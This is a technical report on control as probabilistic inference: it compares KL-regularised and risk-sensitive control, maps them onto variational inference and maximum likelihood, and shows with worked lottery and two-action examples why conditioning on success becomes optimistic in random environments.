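Todorov's controller and Ortega and Braun's decision-maker are both risk-neutral, yet the best value either can achieve is the value a risk-seeking agent would give to the default behaviour. Maddison and colleagues explain this by analogy with variational inference and maximum likelihood. The default behaviour, or reference policy, is like a prior, and the new policy is like an approximate posterior. The KL-regularised value is then a variational lower bound, and the risk-sensitive value of the reference policy corresponds to the marginal likelihood.

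### Success as an imagined observation

Inference needs data, and a control problem has none. The usual remedy is to imagine a binary signal, the optimality variable $O$, which equals 1 when a run counts as a success. Its probability depends on the return:

$$P(O=1 \mid \tau) = c\,e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

where the constant $c$ is small enough to keep the probability at or below 1. Nobody ever observes $O$. The point is to ask which trajectories would be probable if it were 1. With $\rho$ as the reference policy and $p_\rho$ as its distribution over trajectories, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior

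$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p_\rho(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_\rho[e^{\beta R}]}.$$

The constant $c$ cancels here, but it remains in the marginal likelihood, $P(O=1) = c\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[e^{\beta R}]$. Writing $V_\beta(\rho)$ for the risk-sensitive value of the return under $\rho$,

$$\log P(O=1) = \log c + \beta\,V_\beta(\rho).$$

The probability of success therefore has no absolute meaning, but for a fixed $c$ it ranks reference policies exactly as a risk-seeking agent would.

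Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives every step its own optimality variable, which equals 1 with probability $e^{r}$. The reward then cannot be positive, so Levine suggests subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. This is harmless when all runs have the same number of steps, as in Levine's setting. If runs can differ in length, subtracting a positive amount at every step penalises longer runs.

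Defining success for the whole trajectory avoids this. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) choose the constant so that the best possible sequence of controls succeeds with probability 1 (*Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*). In Cliffworld, the thirteen-move route earns the best return, 88. At $\beta = 1$, it would have a success probability of 1, a route with two extra steps would have $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and an immediate fall would have $e^{-188}$.

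The full set of correspondences is as follows.

| Control | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | Hidden variable |
| Success, $O = 1$ | Observed data |
| Reference policy (with the environment) | Prior |
| $e^{\beta R}$, up to a constant | Likelihood |
| New policy (with the environment) | Approximate posterior |
| Reference distribution reweighted by $e^{\beta R}$ | Exact posterior |
| KL-regularised value | ELBO |
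| Risk-sensitive value of the reference | Log marginal likelihood |
| Improving the new policy | Variational inference |
| Improving the reference policy | Maximum likelihood |

Multiplying the two values by $\beta$ and shifting them by $\log c$ gives the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood. Neither step changes which policy is best.

### Deriving the match

For a fixed start state, Maddison and colleagues define the KL-regularised value of a new policy $\pi$ as

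$$\hat V_\beta(\pi,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \frac1\beta\log\frac{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

This is their equation 15, with $\rho$ and $\pi$ in place of their $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The average is over runs of the new policy. Both policies face the same environment, so the transition factors cancel when we divide one trajectory probability by the other:

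$$\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\rho(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Averaging under $\pi$ gives the KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories. Hence $\hat V_\beta(\pi,\rho)$ is the expected return minus $\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,p_\rho)$, which is the objective in the weighted Gibbs formula, and the identity behind that formula gives

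$$\hat V_\beta(\pi,\rho) = V_\beta(\rho) - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q^*).$$

For positive $\beta$, the KL-regularised value of any new policy is therefore at most the risk-sensitive value of the reference. The two are equal if the new policy produces the exact posterior. Maddison and colleagues assume that the policy fully controls the transitions, in which case some policy does produce it, and their equation 16 follows:

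$$\max_\pi \hat V_\beta(\pi,\rho) = V_\beta(\rho).$$

A deterministic environment is enough. Let $f(s,a)$ be the next state, and let $W_t(s)$ be the average of $e^{\beta \times \text{rewards from step } t}$ under the reference, as in the multiplicative Bellman equation. Consider the policy

$$\pi^*_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}\,W_{t+1}(f(s,a))}{W_t(s)}.$$

The multiplicative Bellman equation guarantees that these probabilities sum to one. When we multiply them along a trajectory, each $W$ in a numerator cancels with the same $W$ in the next factor's denominator. The product is therefore $p_\rho(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}/W_0(s_0)$, which equals $q^*(\tau)$.

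### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a bad action with reward 0 and a good action with reward 1. The reference takes the bad action with probability 0.9, and $\beta = 2$. The risk-sensitive value of the reference is

$$\tfrac12\log\big(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{2}\big) = \tfrac12\log 1.639 = 0.247.$$

The exact posterior gives the good action probability $0.1\,e^2/1.639 = 0.451$. A new policy with this probability has an expected reward of 0.451 and a KL divergence of 0.408 from the reference. The penalty is half the divergence, 0.204, which leaves 0.247.

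The statistical calculation is the same. If the good action always counts as a success, the bad action succeeds with probability $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The marginal likelihood is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.135 = 0.222$, and the probability that the agent took the good action, given a success, is $0.1/0.222 = 0.451$.

Any other new policy does worse:

| New policy's probability of the good action | Expected reward | Penalty | KL-regularised value | Shortfall from 0.247 |
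|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.053 | −0.053 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.204 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.516 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.151 | −0.151 | 0.398 |

### Changing the new policy or changing the reference

The reference is fixed throughout that table, so the log marginal likelihood is too. Improving the new policy only brings the bound closer to the log marginal likelihood. Maximum likelihood instead changes the reference to raise the log marginal likelihood itself. If $\theta$ is the reference's probability of the good action, its risk-sensitive value is $\frac12\log(1 + 6.389\,\theta)$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$.

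| Reference's probability of the good action | Risk-sensitive value of the reference | Best new policy's probability of the good action | Penalty for the best new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.247 | 0.451 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.881 | 0.164 |
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Equation 16 equates the best KL-regularised value with the risk-sensitive value of the reference, which is 0.247 in the example. The best risk-sensitive value there is 1, so the equation does not make the two kinds of control equivalent.

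No reference policy can have a risk-sensitive value above the best possible return. In a deterministic environment, a policy that always follows the best trajectory reaches that limit. With no restriction on the policy, maximum likelihood then gives the same answer as maximising expected return, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) derives this equivalence as a special case of a broader problem with separate KL penalties for the policy and the transitions. In a random environment, the two objectives can differ. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2023) stresses that maximising the likelihood of success there is risk-seeking control, not maximisation of expected return.

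The two optimisations are easy to confuse. In *Control as Hybrid Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) fix a uniform prior over actions, so for a given model of the environment the marginal likelihood of optimality is constant, and their algorithm can only tighten the bound on it. Yet they say the goal of control as inference is to maximise that marginal likelihood.

The division between prior and likelihood can also change the result of maximum likelihood, which depends on which part of the model we allow to change, but it doesn't affect exact inference. Levine points out that one can replace any prior over actions with a uniform one by adjusting the reward. In this report's convention, the adjustment adds $\frac1\beta\log\rho(a \mid s)$ to the reward. In the example, the rewards become −0.053 for the bad action and −0.151 for the good one, and the exact posterior still gives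 the good action probability 0.451. But if we now improve the uniform reference by maximum likelihood, it will settle on the bad action, whose adjusted reward is higher.

One objection is that the analogy compares two stages of one procedure, not two rival methods. The EM algorithm alternates between these stages. As *Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the E-step improves the new policy with the reference fixed, and the M-step then updates the reference. Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the first E-step is a KL-regularised control problem, apart from the policy representation.

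The two control objectives answer different questions about one model, as variational inference and maximum likelihood do in statistics, but they lead to different behaviour. With the original reference, KL-regularised control takes the good action 45% of the time, and maximum likelihood always takes it. Furuta and colleagues call this a fundamental difference in what "optimal" means. They classify soft actor-critic, which keeps a uniform reference, as KL control, and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which keeps updating its reference, as EM control.

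The decision to move the reference should depend on whether the penalty represents a real loss. If the reference is the passive motion of a robot arm and departures from it use energy, moving the reference would leave that energy out of the calculation, though the arm would still use it. If the reference is only a first guess at a good policy, there is little reason to keep penalising the agent for departing from it.

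### Whether KL-regularised control is risk-sensitive

KL-regularised control is risk-neutral in the return, because the return enters the objective only through its average. Suppose four actions have rewards 0, 10, 5 and 5, and the reference policy chooses among them uniformly. One new policy chooses with equal probability between the actions worth 0 and 10, and another chooses with equal probability between the two actions worth 5. Both have an expected reward of 5 and a KL divergence of $\log 2$ from the reference, so KL-regularised control ranks them equally. A risk-seeking agent with $\beta = 0.5$ values the first at 8.63 and the second at 5.

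Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, likewise treat KL-regularised control as the risk-neutral member of a larger family, in which a separate parameter sets the risk sensitivity. They note that without the KL cost, the controller would move to the lowest-cost state with certainty.

The risk-seeking part is the valuation of the reference. In the two-action example, the reference has an expected reward of 0.1, but the agent can gain another 0.147 after the penalty by shifting probability towards the good action. If both actions had a reward of 0.1, the expected reward would be the same, but the agent would gain nothing by shifting probability. An agent that can select among the reference's returns therefore benefits from variation in them. *The BAR-SOT Method* (2026) states the same duality for control over an unlimited time, with the weight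 on the KL penalty as the risk parameter.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this valuation to help agents cooperate. The method scores a baseline policy by the value of the best KL-penalised departure from it, then adjusts the baseline to raise that score. This is a form of maximum likelihood when the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting.

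Suppose two agents share a reward of 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise, and each begins by choosing A 10% of the time. For either agent, the expected reward is 1 for A and 1.8 for B, so risk-neutral learners drift towards B. At $\beta = 1$, the risk-seeking values are 7.70 for A and 1.91 for B, so risk-seeking, or optimistic, learners move towards A, the better joint outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of optimism improved coordination on cooperative benchmarks, compared with both risk-neutral learning and earlier heuristics. The benefit depends on the partner learning too. If the partner kept choosing A only 10% of the time, an agent that chose A would earn on average 0.8 less per round than by choosing B.

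### Conditions for an exact match

The match between control and inference, including equation 16, holds under four conditions:

- The probability of success is exponential in the return. If it were proportional to the return itself, for example, the log marginal likelihood would be the logarithm of the expected return plus a constant.
- The risk parameter $\beta$ is positive. For negative $\beta$, the Gibbs formula contains a minimum, so the new distribution is the choice of an adversary rather than the agent.
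- The policy determines the whole distribution over trajectories, either because the environment is deterministic or because the controller sets the transition probabilities, as in Todorov's problems.
- The agent can use any policy, or at least the one that produces the exact posterior.

Real agents often don't meet the last condition. Levine mentions policies limited to a family such as Gaussians, policies represented by a neural network, and policies that have access to only part of the state.

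### Restricted policy classes

If the agent must choose from a class $\Pi$ of policies, the identity behind equation 16 gives the exact loss:

$$V_\beta(\rho) - \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat V_\beta(\pi,\rho) = \frac1\beta\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q^*).$$

The best policy in the class is therefore the one whose trajectory distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior. Hammoud (2026) proves the corresponding result for costs in *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation*, a study of how forecasters combine a model with noisy observations. Hammoud also warns that the policy with the closest joint distribution over states and actions need not have the closest distribution over states alone.

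#### Deterministic policies

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy always follows the same trajectory $\tau$, and its shortfall is $-\frac1\beta\log q^*(\tau)$. The best such policy follows the most probable trajectory under the exact posterior $q^*$, which is the maximum a posteriori estimate.

Restricting the policy to be deterministic can be a poor choice. In the two-action example, the posterior gives the bad action probability 0.549, so the best deterministic policy always takes the bad action. Its value is −0.053, below the 0.1 that the agent would get by following the reference unchanged. The same restriction does not hurt maximum likelihood, because its best reference is deterministic anyway. When actions are continuous and the reference has a smooth density, a deterministic policy has an infinite KL divergence, so, as Hammoud notes, the maximum a posteriori solution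 appears only as a limit of increasingly concentrated policies.

#### Policies that cannot distinguish situations

Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left or right, but cannot tell the first move from the second. Going left and then right earns a reward of 10, going left twice earns 4, and anything else earns 0. The reference chooses each direction with probability ½, and $\beta = 1$. The risk-sensitive value of the reference is 8.62. An agent that knew which move it was making could achieve a KL-regularised value equal to this by going left and then right 99.7% of the time.

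The forgetful agent can only choose one probability $p$ of going left, which it must use for both moves. The three objectives now lead to three different policies:

| Objective | Best probability of going left | Value of that objective |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| KL-regularised value, uniform reference | 0.70 | 3.90 |
| Risk-sensitive value | 0.50 | 8.62 |

The KL-regularised value falls short by $8.62 - 3.90 = 4.72$, which is the KL divergence of the agent's trajectories from the exact posterior. The risk-sensitive objective is highest at $p \approx 0.5$ because that gives the best chance of the 10, even though it lowers the expected return to 3.5. So $\beta$ can affect the maximum likelihood solution even in a deterministic environment if the policy class is restricted.

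Maddison and colleagues give an example in which such a restriction leads a learning algorithm to a worse policy. Their agent acts for two steps in two states that it cannot tell apart, and stays in its current state with probability $p$. Its expected return is $\frac32p^2 - 2p + 1$. An algorithm that climbs this curve from any starting point above $p = 2/3$ ends at $p = 1$, with a return of 0.5, although $p = 0$ has a return of 1. As $\beta$ increases, the range of starting points that lead to $p = 0$ grows until it covers the whole interval. Risk-seeking can therefore help an agent find a policy with a higher expected return, though not always.

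#### Neural networks and Gaussians

A policy network uses one set of weights to produce action probabilities for every state. Tschantz and colleagues compare this to amortised inference, in which one learned function approximates the posterior for every data point, which avoids a separate optimisation for each. Their hybrid method uses the network's output as a first guess and then refines the planned actions for the current state. In a task where the agent had to pass through a small hole in a wall, the refinement dominated early in learning and had a negligible effect by the end.

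On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the hybrid learned faster and reached a higher score than either the network's algorithm or a planner alone. The result comes from one benchmark, and the planner scored lower than in earlier work, which Tschantz and colleagues attribute to using fewer parameters.

Restrictions can also apply to the reference. Wang and colleagues show that model predictive path integral control performs maximum likelihood on a distribution over control sequences. The usual version uses a Gaussian with a fixed spread and adjusts only its mean, so the distribution can never concentrate on the best sequence. The likelihood depends on the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the sequences the Gaussian covers, so the best mean may lie in a broad region of good returns rather than at a narrow peak with a higher return.

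## Why the match fails when the environment is random

Equation 16 requires a policy that produces the exact posterior over trajectories. Usually no such policy exists in a random environment, because the posterior changes the odds of chance events as well as the probabilities of actions. A controller can change only its actions, so if it copies the posterior's action probabilities, it acts as if chance events had the posterior's odds instead of their true odds.

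### A lottery

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that pays 2 and a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise pays nothing. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The ticket has an expected reward of only 0.1, but its risk-sensitive value is

$$\log\big(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}\big) = \log 221.3 = 5.40,$$

against 2 for the safe action. The exact posterior multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward and rescales:

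| Outcome | Reference probability | Exponential of reward | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, pays 2 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.032 |
| Ticket wins, pays 10 | 0.005 | 22,026 | 0.963 |
| Ticket loses, pays 0 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.004 |

Conditioning on optimality therefore picks the ticket with probability 0.968. This makes sense under the posterior, where a ticket wins 99.6% of the time and the average reward is 9.70. In the real lottery, an agent that buys the ticket with that probability earns 0.16 on average.

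KL-regularised control keeps the probability of winning fixed at one in a hundred. The ticket then has an expected reward of 0.1 and the other action has 2, so the Gibbs formula gives a probability of $e^{0.1}/(e^{0.1}+e^{2}) = 0.130$ for choosing the ticket.

The divergence from the exact posterior splits into a part for actions and a part for chance events:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q^*) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\,q^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) + \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t),\,q^*(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

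The risk-sensitive value of the reference is 4.74. Each policy's KL-regularised value falls short of it by the sum of the two parts:

| Probability of buying the ticket | Expected reward | KL-regularised value | Shortfall from actions | Shortfall from odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.65 |
| 0.130 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 2.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.968 | 0.16 | −0.39 | 0 | 5.13 |

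Copying the posterior's action probabilities removes the first shortfall but increases the second, because the agent now plays the lottery at its real odds almost every time. The agent would do better to follow the reference policy unchanged.

Raising $\beta$ normally brings KL-regularised control closer to the policy with the highest expected return. It has the opposite effect on the exact posterior here:

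| β | Ticket's probability under the exact posterior | Ticket's probability under KL-regularised control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.279 |
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.022 |

The exact posterior also barely depends on how bad the losing outcome is. If a losing ticket gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the ticket's risk-sensitive value at $\beta = 1$ would fall only from 5.399 to 5.395. The posterior probability of choosing the ticket would still be 0.968, though its expected reward would be about −990.

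### The two backups

A backup is one application of a Bellman equation to a state. For the exact posterior, the backup is the risk-sensitive recursion for the reference policy, because the probability of success from a state onwards is proportional to the reference policy's $W_t(s)$:

$$Q^{\text{post}}_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V^{\text{post}}_{t+1}(s')},$$

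$$V^{\text{post}}_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q^{\text{post}}_t(s,a)}.$$

Bayes' rule then applies to the next state in the same way as to the action. The probability of a next state, given success, is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance of success from there and rescaled:

$$q^*(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V^{\text{post}}_{t+1}(s')}}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V^{\text{post}}_{t+1}(y)}}.$$

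KL-regularised control lets the agent choose only the action probabilities, so the next state enters through a plain average. Applying the Gibbs formula to the actions then gives the same recursion as in Tishby's later work, here without discounting:

$$Q^{\text{KL}}_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\text{KL}}_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V^{\text{KL}}_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q^{\text{KL}}_t(s,a)}.$$

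The two methods treat actions identically and differ only in how they average over next states. By Jensen's inequality, the log-average-exponential is at least the plain average, so $V^{\text{post}}$ is never below $V^{\text{KL}}$. For small $\beta$, the exact posterior adds a bonus of about $\beta/2$ times the variance of the next state's value. An action can therefore appear more valuable merely because its results are less predictable.

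The difference is larger over long horizons, because a single chance event can affect more of the total reward. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies a "jackpot" problem with two actions. One gives a reward of ¼ per step forever. The other has a small probability of giving a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.975, $\beta = 0.8$ and a jackpot probability of one in 8.9 million, Liu's formulas give the jackpot action a probability of 0.9994 under the exact posterior and 0.0004 under KL-regularised control.

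### Levine's repair

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this bias "optimistic inference" and attributes it to conditioning on reaching the goal. Levine explains it as an unrealistic assumption about control. Exact inference treats the agent as able to change the environment's transition probabilities, with a penalty set by their KL divergence from the true ones. In the lottery, raising the chance of winning from 1% to 99.6% increases the ticket's expected reward to 9.96 and incurs a KL penalty of 4.56. Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward gives the risk-sensitive value of 5.40.

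Levine's repair is to forbid such changes in the approximate posterior:

$$q(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} q(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Only the factors $q(a_t \mid s_t)$ are free. If the start state is random, its distribution must also stay fixed, since conditioning on success would otherwise favour start states from which success is more likely. The true transitions appear in both the numerator and denominator of the log ratio, so they cancel from the ELBO, leaving the KL-regularised value with its plain average over next states. The cancellation also lets an agent estimate the objective from its own runs without knowing the transition probabilities, whereas the objective for the exact posterior contains their logarithms.

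Statisticians call this structured variational inference, because the approximate posterior must keep part of the model's structure. The ELBO is still a valid lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, but in a random environment even the best policy may leave a gap between the two. In the lottery, the best KL-regularised value is 1.45, while the risk-sensitive value of the reference is 4.74. Levine admits the repair is a little unsatisfying, since it gives up the standard procedure of writing down a model and computing its posterior.

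Approximating the posterior does not by itself remove the optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a mean-field approximation, which treats the unknown transition probabilities and the sequence of states as independent. Without the constraint that fixes the transitions, the approximate dynamics still tilt towards high-value next states.

Fixing the transitions is not enough either if we reverse the KL divergence. Levine's method minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,q^*)$, an average over the agent's real runs. Bhole and colleagues compare this with minimising

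$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*,p_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{q^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{q^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, so the minimum is at $\pi(a \mid s) = q^*(a \mid s)$. In the lottery, this gives the probability of 0.968 again, even though $p_\pi$ uses the real odds. The reversed divergence averages over runs drawn from the posterior, where lucky outcomes are more common than under the real odds, and this difference in odds adds the same amount to the divergence for every policy.

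According to *VariBASed* (2026), fitting an agent's model of its environment by the same naive inference also produces optimistic estimates of transitions and rewards. An agent that learned the lottery's odds this way would believe that tickets nearly always win.

### When the two agree

If each action has only one possible result, the posterior has no odds to change. A next state with probability 1 keeps probability 1 after reweighting, and both backups become

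$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}\big(f(s,a)\big),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Conditioning on success and KL-regularised control then produce the same policy.

Suppose the lottery ticket is replaced with a panel of 100 buttons, one of which always pays 10, and the agent knows which one. The reference policy goes to the panel half the time and presses a button at random, so its rewards have the same distribution as in the lottery, but the randomness now comes from the policy instead of the environment. The exact posterior again goes to the panel with probability 0.968 and gets the 10 on 99.6% of those visits. The agent can now do the same, because it can choose the button that pays. Its expected reward is 9.70 and its KL penalty is 4.96, so its KL-regularised value is 4.74, which equals the risk-sensitive value of the reference.

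In a deterministic environment, an agent's attitude to risk does not matter if the penalty counts as part of the return, even though the policy is still random. Ito and Kashima (2024) prove this in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*. As in Todorov's problem, a better action carries a penalty that is larger by exactly its advantage in value. Every trajectory in a deterministic environment therefore has the same return after the penalty, so the agent has no risk to seek or avoid.

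The match holds for Kappen's path-integral problems even though they are random. Over a short time $h$, reweighting the uncontrolled system's next position by $e^{\beta V}$ shifts its mean by $\beta\sigma^2V'h$ and leaves its variance unchanged, to leading order in $h$. A controller can produce the same shift by pushing the system, and the noise condition makes the control penalty equal to the KL penalty for the shift. If the control penalty is larger, the average over uncontrolled runs exceeds what the controller can achieve.

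So a chance event causes no trouble if the controller can change its probabilities, with a penalty of $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence. If the lottery player could change the odds of winning under this penalty, buying the ticket with probability 0.968 would be the right policy. Todorov's controller can do this because it sets the next state's distribution directly.

### Separate weights for actions and chance events

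Bhole and colleagues place the exact posterior and KL-regularised control in one problem. The controller chooses a policy $\pi$ and an imagined set of transition probabilities $\kappa$, with a separate weight on each departure. Their problem uses costs; for rewards, it becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\underset{\kappa}{\mathrm{opt}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\kappa}\Big[R - \frac{1}{\beta_\pi}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)} - \frac{1}{\beta_p}\sum_t\log\frac{\kappa(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

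The policy weight $\beta_\pi$ is positive. If $\beta_p$ is positive, "opt" is a maximum and the agent plans for favourable transitions; if it is negative, "opt" is a minimum and the agent plans for unfavourable ones. In both cases $\kappa$ affects only the plan, and the real environment still follows $p$.

Working backwards from the last step and applying the Gibbs formula twice, once to the next state and once to the action, gives the recursion

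$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta_p}\log\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta_pV_{t+1}(s')},$$

$$V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_\pi}\log\sum_a\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta_\pi Q_t(s,a)}.$$

The optimal policy is $\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta_\pi(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s))}$. As $\beta_p$ approaches zero, the penalty for changing the odds becomes infinite and the first line becomes a plain average. As $\beta_\pi$ grows, the penalty for changing the policy vanishes and the second line becomes a maximum over the actions that the reference allows. Bhole and colleagues get the same two effects by fixing $\kappa = p$ and setting the reference equal to whatever policy the agent is considering, which makes the policy penalty zero.

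The lottery gives a different answer in each special case:

| Problem | $\beta_\pi$ | $\beta_p$ | Probability of buying the ticket | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Risk-seeking control | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 5.40 |
| Soft (KL-regularised) control | 1 | 0 | 0.130 | 1.45 |
| Soft risk-averse control | 1 | −1 | 0.120 | 1.43 |
| Soft, mildly risk-seeking control | 1 | 0.5 | 0.453 | 1.91 |
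| Exact posterior | 1 | 1 | 0.968 | 4.74 |

The exact posterior is thus both soft and risk-seeking, and $\beta$ controls both properties. Raising $\beta$ to make the policy more decisive also makes it more risk-seeking. With separate weights, a designer can adjust each property independently.

In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012), Ortega and Braun had already derived a recursion of this kind for decision trees, in which each node has its own weight. A backgammon program can therefore use a very large weight for its own moves, zero for the dice and a very negative weight for its opponent's moves. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the combinations in between. Bhole and colleagues keep their two weights constant over time.

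Ortega and Braun suggest reading a node's weight as how much control the agent has over it. On this reading, a lottery should have a weight of zero, and the exact posterior is wrong because it gives the lottery the same weight as the agent's own choice. They also relate a positive weight to the number of samples an agent could draw before keeping the best. For a ticket to win as often as it does in the posterior, a buyer would have to draw about 540 outcomes and keep the best.

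#### Why equal weights make the equation linear

Write $z_t(s) = e^{\beta_\pi V_t(s)}$ for the desirability of a state, and let $k = \beta_p/\beta_\pi$. Substituting the first line of the recursion into the second gives

$$z_t(s) = \sum_a\rho(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta_\pi r(s,a)}\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,z_{t+1}(s')^{k}\Big)^{1/k}.$$

The expression in large brackets, with its outer exponent, is a power mean of the next states' desirabilities. When $k = 1$ it is the arithmetic mean, and the equation is linear in $z$. As $k$ approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which KL-regularised control uses. In a deterministic environment the sum has only one term, so the two exponents cancel and the equation is linear for every $k$.

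In the lottery, the ticket's two outcomes have desirabilities of $e^{10}$ and 1. Their mean is 221 at $k = 1$, 6.1 at $k = 0.5$ and 1.1 as $k$ approaches zero. The safe action has a desirability of 7.4, so the ticket looks better only in the first case.

Equal weights restore the other advantages of Todorov's and Kappen's problems. One can estimate a state's value by averaging $e^{\beta R}$ over runs of the reference, and combine the solutions of simple problems into solutions of harder ones. Bhole and colleagues show that this works for ordinary actions in a random environment, where the agent doesn't control the transitions directly. They see the matching weights as a "structural harmony" that these properties require. In a random environment, though, the resulting values are optimistic, because $e^{\beta R}$ gives the lucky reference runs the most weight in the average.

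### When optimism helps and when it misleads

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference, "not a feature". This is right if the goal is a high expected return and the agent cannot control the random outcomes. However, an agent with exponential utility and $\beta = 1$ is right to buy the ticket, since it is worth 5.40 to them and the safe action is worth only 2.

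Optimism can also be harmless in a random environment. If every action adds normal noise of the same variance $v$ to the return, the log-average-exponential adds the same bonus, $\beta v/2$, to each action's expected return, so the ranking of actions does not change. Optimism is dangerous when actions differ in how much good luck they allow.

#### Luck that the agent can repeat

Maddison and colleagues suggest that risk-seeking may help in deterministic environments because an agent can repeat a lucky run exactly. A high return is then rare only because the current policy seldom finds it, as with the panel of buttons.

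Something similar holds when the agent does not know a fixed fact. Suppose the 1% is the agent's belief that a certain machine always pays 10, and that otherwise the machine always pays 0. One try shows which it is. Over $N$ rounds, always choosing the safe action earns $2N$, while trying the machine first earns $0.1N + 1.98(N-1)$ on average. Trying the machine first earns more from $N = 25$ onwards, so even a risk-neutral agent should do so if enough rounds are left. The exact posterior would favour the machine even with a single round left, because this does not depend on the value of finding out.

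*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) lists optimism as one of the exploration benefits of inference-based control. It also notes that risk-seeking weakens the controller's corrections, as in the linear example where a risk-seeking agent cancelled only 40% of the displacement. The exponential likelihood may not suit every account of exploration. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) models exploration by conditioning beliefs on future optimality, and finds that the environment's volatility cancels out of the posterior when the likelihood is exponential. Its model uses a logistic function of the reward instead.

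#### Imitating successful runs

Many learning methods condition on success, though they are not presented as inference. They collect runs, keep those that went well and train a policy to imitate the actions in them. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a gambling example in which Decision Transformers, which predict the action that goes with a requested return, fail even with infinite data. This can happen in the lottery, where every recorded run with a return of 10 contains a ticket purchase, so a policy asked for a return of 10 always buys the ticket.

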